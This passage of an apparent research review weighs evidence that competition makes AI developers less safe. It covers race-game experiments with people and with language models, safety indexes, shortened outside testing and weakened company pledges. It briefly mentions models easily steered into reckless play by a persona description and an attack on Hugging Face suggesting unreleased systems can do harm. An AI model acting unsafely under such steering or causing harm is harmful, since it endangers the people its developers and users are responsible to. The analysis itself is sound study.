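The 10 percent group acted unsafely more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful, because the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also added this group after seeing the first results, so it took part later than the others. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the groups with higher caps. The cap has no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality and treat each pair as a unit.

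### Reacting to a rival and falling behind

After the planned tests failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made from the second round on. The clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. The odds were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

That estimate depends on the statistical model. For players whose own last move was safe, the factor is between 1.8 and 1.9. It falls to 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in a model that allows some pairs to be consistently more reckless than others. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

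The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. The coefficients of its fullest regression imply that the effect of falling behind depends on what happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both players unsafe | −19% |

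Players who were behind took more risk if both players had just been safe, but the pattern reversed if they had just been unsafe themselves. The 34 percent increase is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The experiment offers some support for the prediction that laggards cut corners, but much less than the paper's title suggests.

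Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure in their experiment. Every participant had exactly one rival, and no group developed the technology alone or against several rivals, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Most of the seven models in the main comparison were small and cheap. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent.

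The next table shows how often players were unsafe at each risk cap, for the five models with published figures. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
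| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models acted more safely as the risk rose, as economic theory suggests, though much more gradually than the evolutionary model predicts. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, acting unsafely in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of people's average over the first five rounds but played very differently, hardly reacting to its opponent. In a statistical model that predicts the next choice, the opponent's last move carries 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

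The models were also easy to steer. The researchers told some of them that the executive they were playing liked or disliked risk. The boldest description produced more unsafe play than the most cautious one, by 51 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to their choices.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

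Pham and colleagues also varied the number of competitors, which Domingos and Han did not. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither pattern supports a steady rise in unsafe choices as competitors are added, but the test is poor because each figure comes from only 30 races and larger groups also had to share each round's income among more players. When all five players chose safety, each lost 0.2 points a round.

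Language models therefore can't stand in for people in this game, let alone for companies. A researcher who simulated an AI race with GPT-5-nano would conclude that developers are cautious, but one who used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would conclude the opposite.

### From players to companies

The experiment differs from an AGI race in ways that affect its result. The loser faces no risk, so a player can avoid danger by staying behind. In most AGI models, a catastrophe caused by the leader also kills those behind. Players see their exact risk, while developers have to guess theirs. Players also cannot increase safety without giving up speed, as a developer could by moving compute from customers to safety work.

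A participant had two minutes to make a choice with a few pounds at stake, whereas a company has months, and its investors, staff, customers and regulators may object to a reckless or a cautious decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety. It argues that researchers have to establish competition's effect in the setting they care about.

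Contests outside AI give the prediction about laggards somewhat more support. Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people gamble more when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes more of the prize. Pham and colleagues cite Ozbeklik and Smith's 2017 study of match-play golf as evidence that risk-taking depends on a competitor's standing. But a golfer who gambles risks only a score, so these contests are weak evidence of how people treat a danger to everyone.

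Evidence from a wider range of industries concerns innovation more than safety. Domingos and Han cite work by Aghion and colleagues (2005) that describes an inverted U, in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it. If AGI development followed the same pattern, a new entrant could speed up a race between two developers but slow each developer in a race among many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction about safety could hold in either case, because a developer can spend less on both speed and safety when its budget shrinks.

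### Safety staff and budgets

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The institute asked how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate problems such as users getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects but didn't give their sizes.

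Outsiders can't calculate what share of its resources the industry spends on safety. Percentages cited without identifying the accounts or staff lists they are based on deserve no weight.

Figures with a clear source can also mislead. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI, and promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. The commitment sets no amount for safety research, and it is separate from the company's own research budget. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety is more useful, but it covers only one week, so it can't show whether that share changes when rivals enter or catch up, as the models predict.

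Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. This gap is consistent with a falling safety share, but it would also appear without a race if AI spread quickly to businesses that had not yet written their policies.

### Testing time and the pace of releases

A developer might shorten its safety tests because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

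The Future of Life Institute asked companies how long any outside tester had continuous access to their latest model before release. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than 2 weeks" rather than "more than 3 weeks". Without earlier figures for the same companies, nobody can tell whether competition has shortened this period. Faster automated tests or a shortage of testers could also shorten it. OpenAI reported that the evaluator METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked capacity.

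The order of events may matter more than the number of weeks. OpenAI told the institute that many of the company's teams were already using the model before outsiders finished their safety tests. This early use is a concern if unreleased systems can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. It fits the prediction that developers hurry when rivals are close, but a company without rivals might also want to use its best model at once.

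*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* goes further and concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom. It cites press reports from 2024 and 2025, including one in which OpenAI employees said the company had failed the first test of its safety promises. Such reports can show that a launch was rushed, but to attribute the rush to competition, a researcher would need to know how the same company behaved when its rivals were not as close.

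The pace of releases is an imperfect measure of development speed, even though release dates are public. A developer may release more often because it has more compute or because it has split its improvements into smaller steps. Governments also affect release dates. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, and OpenAI later faced similar restrictions. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so research could speed up while releases slow down.

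### Independent reviews

The index also grades the companies' safety practices on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The lowest scores were xAI's 0.65, DeepSeek's 0.47 and Mistral's 0.33. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous edition had already found the top companies pulling ahead.

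The three highest-scoring companies are also among the most capable developers, which is consistent with the prediction that laggards cut corners. But these companies also have more money for safety teams and face more public attention, which could also explain their scores. The index relies mainly on published documents, so a company can score poorly because it is secretive rather than careless. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which the three lowest-scoring companies did not.

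Changes over time are more informative than the ranking. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades in 2026, Meta received a higher one and three stayed the same. The lower grades could reflect reduced safety effort, but they could also result from the institute's new indicators for serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed.

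The reviewers also have some ties to the theory. Robert Trager, one of the seven, helped write several of the race models in earlier sections, and the Future of Life Institute funded Han's research on race experiments. These ties don't discredit the grades, but they make the grades' agreement with the models weaker evidence than a fully independent result would be.

Changes to the companies' promises provide better evidence that developers respond to one another. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. This resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But this evidence concerns written policies,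 and the companies may also have found their old promises too restrictive once their models approached the danger levels.

Expert opinion supports the concern but doesn't test it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. With practical countermeasures, they put the chance at no more than 10 percent. These experts had read the same arguments and news as everyone else, so their agreement is not independent evidence of how companies behave.

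### Data that would identify the effect of competition

A useful dataset would record how much compute each developer uses each month for capability research, safety research and serving customers, with the same definitions for every developer. It would also include the time from the end of training to internal use and to release, how long outside testers had to test the model, and each developer's own estimate of its lead. METR's pilot project with OpenAI, which assesses some risks on a regular schedule, could supply part of this data.

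To test how competition affects safety, researchers would need events that change the competition a developer faces without changing its own technology. Suppose a data centre fire delays one developer by six months. If its rivals move compute from capability research to safety, or test their next models for longer, their extra lead is a plausible cause. A merger is harder to interpret because it changes the companies' resources and management as well as the number of rivals.

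The suspension of Fable 5 could help test whether weaker competition leads developers to test their models for longer. It took a leading product off the market, so OpenAI and Google had less reason to rush. But it also showed them that the government might block their models, which could make them test for longer even if competition had no effect. Chinese developers faced the same change in competition but had less to fear from American officials. If they slowed down too, competition would be the more likely explanation.

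Because there are so few leading developers, a single event would prove little, and researchers would have to combine evidence from many events. Experiments can provide larger samples. Researchers could randomly assign people to develop a technology alone or against one, two or four rivals, first with a fixed pool of resources and then with extra resources for each entrant. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would show whether being behind causes risk-taking. In the existing experiment, players' positions partly reflect their earlier choices, because they often got ahead by being unsafe. Other groups could face a disaster that ruins everyone, or have the option of a visible pause.

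Companies are unlikely to publish monthly compute figures that their rivals could read. If Illinois asked them to, the auditors it will require from 2028 could collect the figures in confidence and release them a year or two later.
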